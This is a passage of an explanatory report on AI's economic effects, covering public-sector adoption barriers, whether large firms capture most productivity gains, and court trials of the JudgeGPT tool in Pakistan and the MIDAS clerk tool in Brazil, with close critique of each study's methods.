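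Some government documents from before the briefing addressed part of this criticism. The minister's note said that officials were strengthening the method and planned to publish peer-reviewed findings. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* tells departments to test best, central and worst cases, and warns that automated tools may increase the number of incorrect decisions. The government also plans an AI Economics Institute, which Parker welcomes. But the framework offers every department the job-advert method as a ready-made tool, and the briefing warns that such tools spread the weaknesses of the original studies.

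The Ada Lovelace Institute isn't against using AI in public services. In its small study, social workers thought transcription tools could improve the speed and quality of their work. But some managers hinted that they would use the saved time to increase caseloads. Parker points out that this might raise output at first but lower productivity later if it caused stress and more staff left.

### How underused is government?

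None of these estimates shows how much public servants already use AI. The March 2025 survey by Esnaashari and colleagues suggests that many were using it by then. In the UK, 55% of respondents had used generative AI at work, compared with 22% in the team's 2023 survey.

| | Have used generative AI at work | Report that their organisation has adopted AI | Users who say it has raised what is expected of them |
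|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | 55% | 36% | Under 20% |
| **Seven EU countries** | 65% | 19% | Under 20% |
| **US** | 70% | 32% | Under 20% |
| **South Africa** | 84% | Just over 50% | Over 50% |

Without South Africa, the overall share who say more is expected of them would be below 20% instead of 29%. South Africa also has the highest organisational adoption, which may mean employers ask for more output once they have provided the tool themselves. But South African respondents were younger, and more of them were supervisors or worked in technology, so the pattern could have other causes.

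The sample has serious limits besides its recruitment through a paid research website. Respondents in every country answered in English, and Esnaashari and colleagues did not weight the results to match the public sector workforce. The EU group had only 568 people, including 59 in France. Of that group, 41% were under 30 and 41% worked in education. The usage figures also include people who had tried AI and stopped. A teacher or nurse may not know what their employer has formally adopted.

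The think tank Re:State found a much lower figure in 2025, according to Hill. Of the 1,265 UK civil servants it surveyed, 30% said they used AI in their work, and 59% of those users at least sometimes used tools their department hadn't provided. Both results could be right, because Esnaashari and colleagues' UK sample consisted largely of people in schools, health care and local government.

Whether government underuses language models therefore depends on the task. More than 70% of the generative AI users in Esnaashari and colleagues' survey wrote emails with it, while work directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. Many public servants already used AI for drafting, often through a consumer chatbot. AI that could read a claimant's file, check it against the rules and prepare a decision was probably much rarer.

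Many staff already have the help with emails and reports that a subscription would give them, which weakens the argument that a subscription is enough. An official account would still be safer for confidential documents and would reach people who have avoided consumer tools. But the larger remaining gains are probably in casework, and achieving them would be a large project. An assistant would need access to records, rules about who is responsible for mistakes, and changes to how cases move between people.

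### Why an agency might not take the gain

Even if AI could save a government agency a lot of time, the agency may have little reason to use it. Hill, Re:State's director of strategy, argues that competition drives firms to find the best use of a new technology, because those that succeed win customers and the rest must copy them or lose business. A benefits office doesn't face this pressure, because it doesn't lose claimants to faster offices. Hill expects government to follow the private sector slowly, as it did with PCs and cloud computing, and mainly to cut costs.

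Buying the tools is hard as well. In 2025 the UK government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Hill points out that none of the three was on the main lists of approved suppliers through which departments buy almost all their technology. Some teams could reach the models through existing cloud contracts, but their own purchasing staff weren't sure whether this was allowed. Officials also fear being blamed for choosing a supplier that the department later can't leave. These are reasonable worries, but Hill thinks that together they cause paralysis. (The consultancy Accenture supported the Re:State paper that the essay introduces.)

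MPs on the Public Accounts Committee have similarly blamed repeated delays and cost overruns in procurement partly on government's failure to act as an "intelligent customer", according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*.

Budgets are another obstacle. Only 43–46% of government digital spending comes from day-to-day budgets, according to *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a report by the Commons science committee. The rest is capital, which suits building a system better than paying for an annual subscription. The committee wants to raise the day-to-day share to 75%. A manager whose team saves time may also be unable to move staff to a busier office in another department, and could lose part of next year's budget by admitting that the team needs fewer hours.

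Hill argues that if nobody changes staffing, targets or procedures, workers keep the benefit by working a little less hard on the same workload. That would fit the survey, in which most users felt more productive and few outside South Africa thought more was expected of them. Hill proposes putting centrally funded technical teams inside departments, letting them choose where AI would help most, and releasing more money as they show results.

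Ministers can also force departments to spend less by cutting their budgets in advance. The 2025 Spending Review required every department to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. But such a cut takes the same share from an office with a backlog as from one with time to spare, unless managers can move money between them.

Small firms face almost the opposite situation. They have competitors, the owner can buy a subscription in an afternoon, and the business keeps any time that AI saves. But they lack someone who can work out where AI would help and notice when it is wrong. CBI and Oliver Wyman's *The Adoption Decade* (2026) lists an unclear business case, fragmented guidance and shortages of skills and confidence among the barriers for British firms in general. These barriers are probably harder for small firms to overcome than for large ones.

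## The case that large firms will take most of the gains

The case for large firms starts with the costs of adopting a language model beyond the subscription. To get much out of the model, a firm may have to connect it to the firm's records, correct those records, decide who checks the output, train staff and change how work passes between teams. Much of this costs about the same whether 20 or 20,000 people use the result, so the cost per worker falls as the firm grows.

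Large firms can also have better data. The software company in the customer support study could train its assistant on a huge number of past chats, which a firm with three support staff doesn't have.

"Large firms will take most of the gains" can mean that large firms are more likely to use AI, gain more per worker, or end up with more of the total. These claims need different evidence. For example, if large firms employed three quarters of all workers and used AI no better than anyone else, they would still get about three quarters of the gains.

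### Twenty workers or twenty thousand

Here is an example with invented figures. A subscription costs £300 per worker a year and saves time worth £400. A firm can also build AI into its own systems, which costs another £200,000 a year regardless of the firm's size and raises the value of the time saved to £1,200 per worker.

| Net result per worker per year (invented) | Firm with 20 workers | Firm with 20,000 workers |
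|---|---|---|
| **Subscription only** | £100 gain | £100 gain |
| **Subscription and own system** | £9,100 loss | £890 gain |

The system raises the gain from AI by £800 per worker, so it becomes worth building at 250 workers. That makes it worthwhile for the large firm but not for the small one, which does better with only the subscription. Although both firms use AI, the large firm gains almost nine times as much per worker.

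In practice, some costs rise with the size of the firm. Training takes time from every worker, and a large company may have dozens of incompatible record systems and several departments that must agree on a change. If building the system cost £500 per worker in both firms, both would gain £400 per worker and size would make no difference. The example also counts saved time at its full value, which is right only if the firm has a use for it.

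### Investment first, gains later

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, gives the best-known explanation of why gains might take years to appear. It concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use but only after a lot of complementary investment. Statisticians count the hours spent training staff, tidying data and improving procedures as a cost, but mostly don't count the results as output.

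Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce £100,000 of output a year. For one year, ten of them stop their usual work to clean up records and redesign procedures. Output falls from £10 million to £9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm has made something valuable. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and produce 5% more than they originally did. Measured productivity rises by almost 17%, which overstates the improvement because the previous year's output was unusually low. On a graph, the dip and climb look roughly like a J.

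Large firms can more easily get through the initial dip in productivity when they adopt language models. A company with 20,000 workers can assign a project team to the work and borrow to pay for it, while a firm with 20 would have to spare two people for a year.

The theory is hard to test early on, because a technology that never raises productivity also looks disappointing in its first years. Firms that adopted AI long ago should provide a better test, and so far their results offer the theory little support. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, a study of Irish firms from 2013 to 2024, found that the gains from adopting AI were on average small, delayed and short-lived, though some groups of firms did better. A J-curve would explain the delay but not why the gains were short-lived. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that among the largest American companies,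 deeper adoption did not consistently go with higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. Both study periods began long before ChatGPT, so the findings are better evidence about older kinds of AI than about language models.

### How much more large firms use AI

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026), published by the Bennett School at Cambridge, found that the share of firms with 250 or more employees using AI rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. The share among firms with fewer than 50 employees rose far less, to 26%.

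The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the results of the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| **1–4** | 23.3% |
| **5–9** | 21.1% |
| **10–19** | 22.1% |
| **20–49** | 23.8% |
| **50–99** | 27.9% |
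| **100–249** | 33.5% |
| **250 or more** | 40.7% |

Adoption hardly varies with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees, and the very smallest firms are slightly ahead of those with 5 to 19. These figures are easier to explain if almost any firm can take out a subscription and size begins to matter for larger projects. If fixed costs were the main obstacle at every size, adoption should rise steadily with firm size.

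Small firms have also started to move. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between December 2025 and May 2026 adoption grew only among firms with 20 or more staff, and that under 20% of those with four or fewer used AI. Willison's average for the smallest firms is already several points higher. (Earlier Census figures are much lower for every size, partly because until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services".)

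A firm's industry may matter more than its size in determining whether it uses AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) concludes this from the payment records of Ramp, a corporate card provider. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Small businesses were less likely to do so than medium and large ones, but the differences between industries were much bigger. Ramp's customers are not representative of American business, and the data leave out free tools. AI use also varied a lot by industry in the Census figures for May 2026, from about 14% in retail to almost 40% in information, which includes software and publishing. A small software firm may therefore be more likely to use AI than a large retail chain.

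Good management is another possible explanation. Poquiz and Nguyen found that British firms were more likely to use AI in 2023 if they set targets, reviewed performance and trained their staff. These habits probably make complementary investment easier, and small firms can have them too. The firms using AI were no more productive than other firms that year, although it was very early to expect a difference.

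Counting firms also exaggerates the gap between large and small ones. Suppose each worker at every firm independently has a 5% chance of using AI that the employer provides. About 19% of four-person firms would then have at least one user, compared with almost all firms of 250 people. A survey of firms would show a very large gap in adoption even though workers at both were equally likely to use AI. Many real firms do use AI narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a more detailed Census survey, reports that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or finance.

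### Europe's evidence on gains per worker

The strongest evidence that large firms gain more from AI once they adopt it comes from Europe. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) links firms' accounts to an annual European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the US, all outside finance. In this survey, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49.

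Well-run firms may be both more productive and quicker to adopt AI, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that were similar in innovation, investment, management and finance. They used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's. For example, a Spanish toolmaker with 100 staff would get the rate of its American counterparts. That rate reflects how attractive AI is to toolmakers of this size, and the Spanish firm's managers can't have influenced it. The researchers then estimated how strongly this predicted adoption was associated with higher productivity, controlling for country, sector, year and the firm's finances.

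One study found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, with medium and large firms gaining the most. The gains were also larger where firms invested in software, data and staff training. They came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment, software and other capital to work with. Firms didn't cut jobs in the short run, and wages were higher at firms that used AI.

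The argument about fixed costs predicts this result, but the method assumes that the American adoption rate affects European productivity only through AI. That may not hold, because the kinds of firm that adopted AI early in the US probably also adopted cloud computing early, on both sides of the Atlantic, and the estimate would credit AI with some of the benefit of cloud computing. The method also uses only 800 American firms to represent 12,000 European ones across many sectors and sizes. Firms also chose their own training budgets, so those that trained more may have had other advantages.

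The survey's definition of AI is a bigger problem for language models, because it asks about "big data analytics and AI" together. A factory that forecasts demand from its sales records could count as a user without having a language model. Such analytics often needs a firm's own data, software and specialists, which gives large firms an advantage. That advantage may be much smaller for language models, which anyone can open in a browser. The paper also appeared in January 2026 and relies on company accounts, so it can't reflect any model released since then.

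### What finance executives report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) studied technology closer to today's in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Around the end of 2025, they asked 734 American finance executives what AI had changed at their firms that year and what they expected it to change in 2026. They counted firms with at least 500 employees as large.

| | Large firms | Small firms |
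|---|---|---|
| **Median AI spending expected for 2026** | $300,000 | $12,500 |
| **Median AI spending per employee, 2026** | $258 | $357 |
| **Reported effect on output per worker, 2025** | +2.1% | +1.7% |
| **Expected effect on output per worker, 2026** | +3.1% | +3.0% |
| **Expected effect on revenue, 2026** | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| **Expected effect on employment, 2026** | −0.7% | +0.1% |
| **Implied productivity gain, 2026** | +2.4% | +1.6% |

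When executives gave the effect on output per worker directly, large and small firms expected almost the same gain for 2026. A difference appears only in the implied gain, which Baslandze and colleagues calculated by subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue. (The rounded figures don't subtract exactly.)

Nearly all of that difference comes from jobs. Both groups expected AI to add about 1.8% to revenue, but large firms expected to employ fewer people and small firms slightly more. Revenue per worker would therefore rise faster at large firms, which is a real difference in productivity. However, it doesn't suggest that their size lets them produce or sell more with AI. They may simply have more clerical posts to cut, as they expected a larger fall in the share of staff doing routine clerical work.

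Executives in the survey also perceived larger productivity gains than their answers about revenue and employment implied. Across all firms, they put the gain in output per worker at 1.8% in 2025, while the implied gain was 0.6%. For 2026 they expected 3.0%, and the implied gain was 1.8%.

In *AI, productivity, and work*, a shorter account of the survey, Baslandze and colleagues connect this gap to the J-curve. Staff may finish tasks faster while still experimenting and learning, and better products may take time to raise revenue. They note that the gain executives perceived in 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026, as it would if revenue lagged by about a year. But the 2026 figure is the same executives' forecast, so the match shows only that they expected a delay.

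A less encouraging explanation is slack, since executives may count saved time as higher productivity even if nobody uses it. In that case the missing revenue won't arrive next year either, unless demand grows or the firm cuts hours. Executives may also be too optimistic about a tool they have just paid for. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because even the "implied" figure comes from executives' opinions about how AI affected revenue and employment. The executives also answered in ranges, and the researchers counted any increase between 1% and 5% as 3%, although other conversions gave similar results.

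A larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found even smaller effects. It covered senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives thought it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The average effect was 0.29%, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). If the 89% had no gain, the other 11% must have averaged about 2.6%.

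Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Those at larger firms expected bigger productivity gains and bigger job cuts, as in the American survey. Larger firms were also more likely to use AI already.

The US adoption rate in this survey was 78%, far above any rate in the Census data. Giving more weight to large employers raises the rate, but not enough to explain the whole difference. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of American firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. The wording of the question and who answers it must also matter a great deal. Comparing large and small firms within one survey is therefore safer than comparing adoption rates between surveys.

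### Renting AI instead of building it

The strongest reply to the argument about fixed costs is that firms can now rent most of what they once had to build. The AI company pays for the data centre and training the model, then spreads the cost over millions of customers. A six-person business can use the same model as a bank, and can cancel next month if it isn't useful.

The spending figures largely support this. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. Large firms put more into their own hardware and software. Only about 15% of the implied productivity gain for 2026 came from capital deepening, whereas Aldasoro and colleagues attributed the European gain to it. The two studies covered different countries and measured capital differently, but one would expect this contrast if the European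 firms had mostly built their AI and the American ones had mostly rented it.

The amounts are also small. The typical small firm planned to spend $357 per employee in 2026, or about $30 a month. Large firms planned to spend less per employee, perhaps because some costs are still fixed, or because large firms negotiate discounts and employ many people who don't work at a computer.

Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI had larger implied gains than those that didn't, but that the amount they invested made only a modest difference. If the main benefits came from expensive custom systems, the heavy spenders should have been well ahead. They may still pull ahead, since most had only just started and their gains would come later if they followed a J-curve. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better, though this may be because successful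 firms have more money to spend on it.

Small firms also seem to use AI for different things. In the American survey, implied gains were larger at firms that bought AI to develop products or to reach and serve customers. The link with reaching and serving customers weakened when the researchers gave larger firms more weight, so it probably came mainly from small firms. For example, a small business that has never had a marketing department can start advertising properly with an AI subscription. Cutting costs mattered more at large firms.

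But renting doesn't remove every fixed cost. Somebody still has to keep the model's price list up to date and decide which replies can go out unchecked, and a small firm often has no specialist to do it. Large and small firms gave similar reasons for not investing in AI: they thought the technology was immature or its abilities uncertain, their staff lacked training, or they worried about privacy. Training is part of the complementary investment, so a cheap subscription only partly solves the problem.

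Software suppliers can spread some of these remaining costs across many firms. In the invented example, one supplier could build a system for 1,000 firms with 20 workers each. The £200,000 would again come to £10 per worker, and each small firm would gain £890 per worker, less the supplier's profit. This should work well for dentists or estate agents, whose records and procedures differ little from firm to firm, but it would work badly for a firm that makes unusual machine parts and keeps its records in its own way. Language models can also write software, so custom systems are probably getting cheaper, which would let smaller firms afford them.

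### Large firms' share of the total

Large firms would get most of the gains even if AI helped every worker equally, because they employ most workers. In the US, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but only 26.6% of employment, according to TechInformed. Firms with at least 50 employees employ the other 73.4% of workers, so they would get about 73% of the total gain.

Differences in adoption raise that share only slightly. In the Census figures, about 23% of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI, compared with 28% to 41% of larger firms, depending on their size. If every worker at a firm that uses AI gained the same amount, firms with at least 50 employees would get 77% to 83% of the total gain. Their share would be higher if they also gained more per worker, but apart from the planned job cuts, there is only weak evidence that they do so with language models.

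A firm that becomes more productive may not keep the gain. Competition can force it to lower its prices, AI companies can charge more for their models, and workers can win higher wages, as the European results suggest some did.

Even if large firms take most of the gains, that is a poor reason for a government to spend its AI budget on them. Most can pay for AI themselves, so a subsidy could easily fund projects they would have done anyway. Public money does more where it changes what a firm does, for example by paying for a shared system that no single small business could afford, though the small businesses would still have to use it.

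## What happened when backlogged courts were given AI tools

Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, 82% of them in the trial courts, which hear most disputes and prosecutions first. The country has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the EU and 30 in England and Wales. Before the JudgeGPT trial, only about a quarter of participating judges were familiar with language models.

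Mehmood and colleagues published the trial's main results in July 2026. They estimate that a district with a typical share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. The trial was large and many judges used the tool, but the evidence that it caused the increase is much weaker than one would expect from a randomised trial.

### How JudgeGPT finds case law

JudgeGPT looks like an ordinary chatbot and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, but it can also search 128,292 court rulings and 943 Pakistani laws. Most of the rulings come from a database that Pakistani judges already used when drafting judgments.

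When a judge types a question, the system chooses search terms and runs a keyword search on the library, which the developers divided into passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments). The model receives the question with the ten best matches and writes an answer with footnotes that link to the original passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented precedents less likely and lets the judge check each citation. But a keyword search can miss a relevant ruling that uses different words, and the model can still misread a passage.

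Judges most often used JudgeGPT to ask about the law. The average judge used about 40% of conversations for general legal questions, 17% to improve existing text and 15% to get new text. In about 18%, the judge asked for something closer to a decision, such as who should win on the facts given.

### Three groups from two lotteries

The trial had three groups. The largest, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the same course without JudgeGPT.

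Both courses consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with home assignments and a final project. The targeted course taught judges which tasks suit a language model and how to check its answers. In every group, judges could earn a certificate, and the organisers promised to invite the top 1% to a symposium in Zurich.

The three groups came from two lotteries, one for the first 979 volunteers and another for 580 who signed up later, according to the design that Mehmood and colleagues registered in October 2024.

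| Judges | What they received | Lottery | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **487** | JudgeGPT and targeted training | First | March 2024 |
| **492** | JudgeGPT and targeted training | First | September 2024 |
| **218** | JudgeGPT and targeted training | Second | February 2025 |
| **180** | JudgeGPT and general course | Second | February 2025 |
| **182** | General course only | Second | February 2025 |

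(The plan changed along the way. *Update Document April 2024 Re-randomization* (2024) describes pooling the 492 judges with 205 new volunteers and drawing again, but the team later dropped this idea.)

The last three rows can be compared fairly with each other. Adding the first two gives a much larger sample but mixes in people who volunteered earlier and differed somewhat from the rest. For example, they rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 among later volunteers.

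### What targeted training changed

Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the group without JudgeGPT, while those who took the general course sent only about 25 more. This may be partly because the judges with targeted training had their accounts for almost a year longer. But 40 weeks after getting access, they had still sent more than 200 prompts on average, compared with fewer than 50 for judges who took the general course.

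Some of the prompts were for homework, because the targeted course set five assignments that required AI. Active users sent 76 prompts each in March 2024, compared with about 26 in August.

The targeted course also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for editing and summarising and less for open legal questions, as their teachers had advised. A judge can quickly compare an edited paragraph with the original, but checking the answer to an open question may take as long as researching the question.

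The effect on AI use in general is less clear. In a follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT used generative AI at work at least once or twice a week, so many had found other tools. Targeted training raised this share by 13 percentage points across all three waves. Among the 218 judges from the second lottery, however, the increase was about 8 points, compared with 7 for judges who took the general course, and neither increase was statistically significant. About a third of the 218 never received an account because they hadn't completed a survey, which probably weakened the effect.

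The number of active JudgeGPT users has since fallen from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 registered. Judges may have moved to newer chatbots or found JudgeGPT less useful than they had hoped.

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that gains in output may depend on targeted training. This is plausible, since judges have to use a tool to benefit from it. But the trial hasn't tested the idea, because the general course started in 2025 and the court records they analysed end in 2024.

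### What 6.3% implies for each judge

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. For each district, they divided the number of judges trained in March 2024 (487 in total) by the number of judges sitting there in 2023. They then tested whether resolved cases rose more in 2024, relative to the previous three years, in districts where this share was higher.

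A district would resolve an estimated 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had the training than if none did. If 20% of judges had it, which is the median share, the estimated gain would be 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the 29,200 that an average district resolves.

If nobody else changed their pace, the trained fifth of judges produced the whole 6.3% gain, so each of them resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 ÷ 0.20). Mehmood and colleagues calculate 33%, or 462 extra cases a year for a judge who would otherwise decide about 1,380. The judges only got the tool in March, so those extra cases would have to fit into roughly ten months, which makes the gain closer to 40% while they had it.

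This is more than twice the 15% gain among customer support agents, whose assistant suggested replies throughout the working day. Trained judges sent JudgeGPT about five prompts a week. Over the period the 2024 figures cover, they would have resolved more than two extra cases for every prompt.

Working hours don't explain the increase in cases well either. Judges reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or roughly 37 minutes per case. Each prompt would have had to save well over an hour to free enough time for 462 more cases, and that would still leave no time for the extra hearings. The judges didn't report working longer hours.

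A gain of a third from so little use is possible, but it needs stronger evidence than district totals can provide. A judge could reuse one good draft order in dozens of similar cases, and trained judges may have passed on tips to their colleagues. Trained judges may also have cleared more of the easy cases, which count as much as difficult ones.

### Problems with the district figures

The estimate is the same 1,848 extra cases for any district with 20% of its judges trained, regardless of its size. The two trained judges in a district of 10 would have to resolve 924 extra cases each, compared with about 46 each for the 40 trained judges in a district of 200. Measuring the gain as a percentage of each district's usual output would avoid this problem.

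The paper's summary statistics also give impossible values for the share of trained judges, which can't exceed 1 but has an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The median of 0.20 looks reasonable, so the problem probably affects only some districts. Perhaps those districts' records listed hardly any judges in 2023, or the researchers accidentally used the number of trained judges instead of the share. If these values went into the main calculation, a few extreme districts could have largely determined the result. The estimated gain remained positive when Mehmood and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out one region at a time, so a single region is unlikely to explain all of it.

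A second version of the analysis uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges and controls for court size. It implies that if a district with five trained judges trained five more, it would resolve about 15,000 more cases a year. That is 3,000 for each newly trained judge, more than twice what an average judge decides in a year. This estimate must therefore include the effect of something besides JudgeGPT, and the main estimate may too.

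### Districts with more volunteers

The lottery determined which volunteers got the tool first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and ten volunteer in one but only two in the other. If the lottery picks half of the volunteers in each, 25% of judges are trained in the first district and 5% in the second, a difference due entirely to volunteering.

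Districts with many volunteers might have more ambitious judges, better computers or a senior judge pushing for reform. Mehmood and colleagues compare each district with its own past, which removes any advantage that stays the same from year to year. They also found that, before the trial, districts with higher and lower shares had similar caseloads, staffing and trends in resolved cases. But a district with many volunteers could still have improved more in 2024 for other reasons. The paper doesn't report a better test, which would compare districts where the same share of judges had volunteered but different numbers won the first lottery.

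This matters especially because 2024 was an unusual year. Trial courts resolved 3.7 million cases in 2021, 1.8 million in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. If the 487 trained judges each resolved 462 extra cases, they would account for about 225,000 of the 1.65 million increase in 2024, or roughly a seventh. Something else caused most of the increase, and if it affected the volunteers' districts slightly more than others, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include that difference.

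The 492 judges in the second wave of training started using JudgeGPT in September 2024, but the calculation treats them as untrained. Districts with many volunteers probably also had more second-wave judges, so some of the gain credited to the first wave may have come from the second.

The trial is good evidence that judges in busy courts will use a language model after training, but without judges' individual records it is weak evidence about how many more cases they resolve. The true gain per judge is probably well below a third. Individual records for March to September 2024 would settle much of the question, because during those months 487 judges had the tool and 492 from the same lottery were waiting for it.

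### Appeals and written judgments

Faster decisions could be worse. Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals within the district courts, where a different judge reviews the original decision. There were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases on average, and the rate was lower by less than 0.2 at the median share of trained judges. This fall was not significant under the strictest corrections. It is mildly reassuring, because careless decisions should lead to more appeals, but the exposure measure has the same problems here. Many losing parties also can't afford to appeal, and it will be years before anyone knows how many decisions the higher courts overturned.

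To study the writing itself, the team collected about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted through their courses. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that it was impractical to have lawyers assess so many, so a GPT model compared judgments the same judge had written before and after the course, with no indication of which came first. It chose the later judgment as better 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for those without JudgeGPT.

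The comparison covered only 259 judges, and a more cautious statistical test could not rule out that the tool had no effect. Oddly, the model tended to rate judges without JudgeGPT as having got worse. This may reflect which judgments they chose to submit.

Two Pakistani lawyers checked the method by rating 90 pairs each. Leaving out ties, the model agreed with the lawyers 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). Guessing would give 50%. But the model may favour the kind of polished prose that language models write, and the decision in a well-written judgment can still be wrong.

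Judgments from the group with targeted training contained more text that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. The researchers found no clear change in the judgments' length, readability, or bias concerning women or religion.

### What the return of $38.5 per dollar means

The paper's estimate of $38.5 saved for every dollar spent starts from the 33% gain per judge. Ten judges without JudgeGPT would decide 1,150 cases a month. With it, each would decide 153.5, so seven and a half judges could do the same work. Mehmood and colleagues round this up to eight.

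The other two judges would have cost $12,323 a year each, or $24,646 together. Running JudgeGPT for the remaining eight costs $624, so the net saving is $24,022, or 38.5 times the cost of the tool.

Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the figure only shows what the extra capacity would cost in salaries, and nobody actually saved this money. A court with a backlog would normally keep all ten judges and decide more cases, so the public would benefit from faster decisions rather than lower spending. The figure leaves out the wages of the people who built and maintained the tool. When the researchers raised the cost from $6.50 to $20 per user per month to allow roughly for such expenses, the return fell to $11.8.

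The return depends heavily on how much more work each judge can do. If each did 10% more, the court would need 9.1 judges to do the work of ten. Rounding that up to ten would leave no saving, while using the exact figure would give a return of about $15 per dollar.

JudgeGPT doesn't need a large gain to be worthwhile, because running it costs only $78 per judge a year, about 0.6% of a judge's salary. Nine extra cases a year would cover the running costs, though not the development or training. In Brazil, where a trial judge earns roughly seven times as much, a tool with the same running costs would pay for itself even more easily.

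### Grouping similar rulings in Fortaleza

The Brazilian state of Ceará had more than a million pending cases at the end of 2025. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) reports on a pilot of an AI tool called MIDAS in the courts of the state capital, Fortaleza. The Inter-American Development Bank supported and published the study.

MIDAS compares the text of judges' rulings and groups similar ones. It isn't a chatbot and doesn't draft anything. After each ruling, a clerk may have to prepare what the study calls a case file, a document that puts the ruling into effect, such as a summons or a notice to the parties. If ten rulings order summonses in ten debt cases, a clerk would normally open and analyse each one separately. With MIDAS, the clerk analyses the group once and produces all ten documents together, changing only the names, addresses and amounts.

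The pilot ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 with 62 clerks, of whom 37 used MIDAS and 25 worked as before. The clerks using MIDAS produced about 10 more case files a day, an increase of 37%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 19. The gain was still about 8 files a day after Pierri and colleagues excluded everyone who had ever produced more than 100 in a day, so the result did not depend on a few exceptional clerks.

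They also calculated that MIDAS cut the time per file from 16 minutes to 12. Nobody timed the clerks. The calculation assumes that they spent eight hours a day on nothing but case files and produced 30 without MIDAS and 40 with it. (An increase of 10 files can only be 37% if the starting point is about 27, which would make both times slightly longer.)

The study randomised some of the rulings but not the clerks. A computer program shuffled the rulings within each group and set some aside for clerks without MIDAS, which should have given clerks with and without the tool similar work. But the clerks who had the tool may have been faster or more motivated to begin with.

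The two groups of clerks also handled different work. Urgent rulings couldn't wait for MIDAS to collect similar ones, so about 90% of them went to the clerks without it. They made up 44% of those clerks' files, but only 2% of the files handled by clerks with MIDAS. Adjusting for urgency and type of ruling left the estimated gain almost unchanged, at 10.5 files a day. The mix of work is therefore a less likely explanation for the gain, but the adjustment can't account for how much stopping for urgent files slows a clerk down.

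Pierri and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because 22 of the 37 clerks with MIDAS spent part of their time working the old way. It would be a lower bound if the two groups of clerks were otherwise equally productive, but the study can't establish that.

The median ruling waited six days for its case file in the MIDAS group and one day in the other. Much of this gap comes from urgent rulings, but even among those with normal priority, the medians were six days and two. One likely reason is that rulings had to wait until there were enough similar ones to group. The groups also differed in other ways, so MIDAS may not have caused the whole delay. Still, a clerk can finish more files a day while each party waits longer, especially if the office has enough staff to handle rulings as they arrive. With a long backlog, similar rulings are already there to group, so the wait for more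 should matter less.

The pilot did not measure the quality of the files or its effect on the backlog. A mistake by MIDAS shouldn't change the outcome of a case, because the judge has already ruled and the clerk still controls the document. But a clerk working through a large group of rulings could miss one that needed something different. And if the next step in most cases is another decision by the judge, speeding up the clerks might only leave cases waiting for the judge instead.

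### What a court without a backlog would add

In both countries, staff who finished early had more work to start on, so the results fit the queue model. But neither study included a court without a backlog, where judges might have had little reason to use the tool.

The studies also do not show how much the lack of earlier AI use mattered. Fortaleza's clerks had been handling repetitive rulings one at a time, and much of the gain from MIDAS may have come from reorganising that step, which any office could have done earlier, with or without a backlog.

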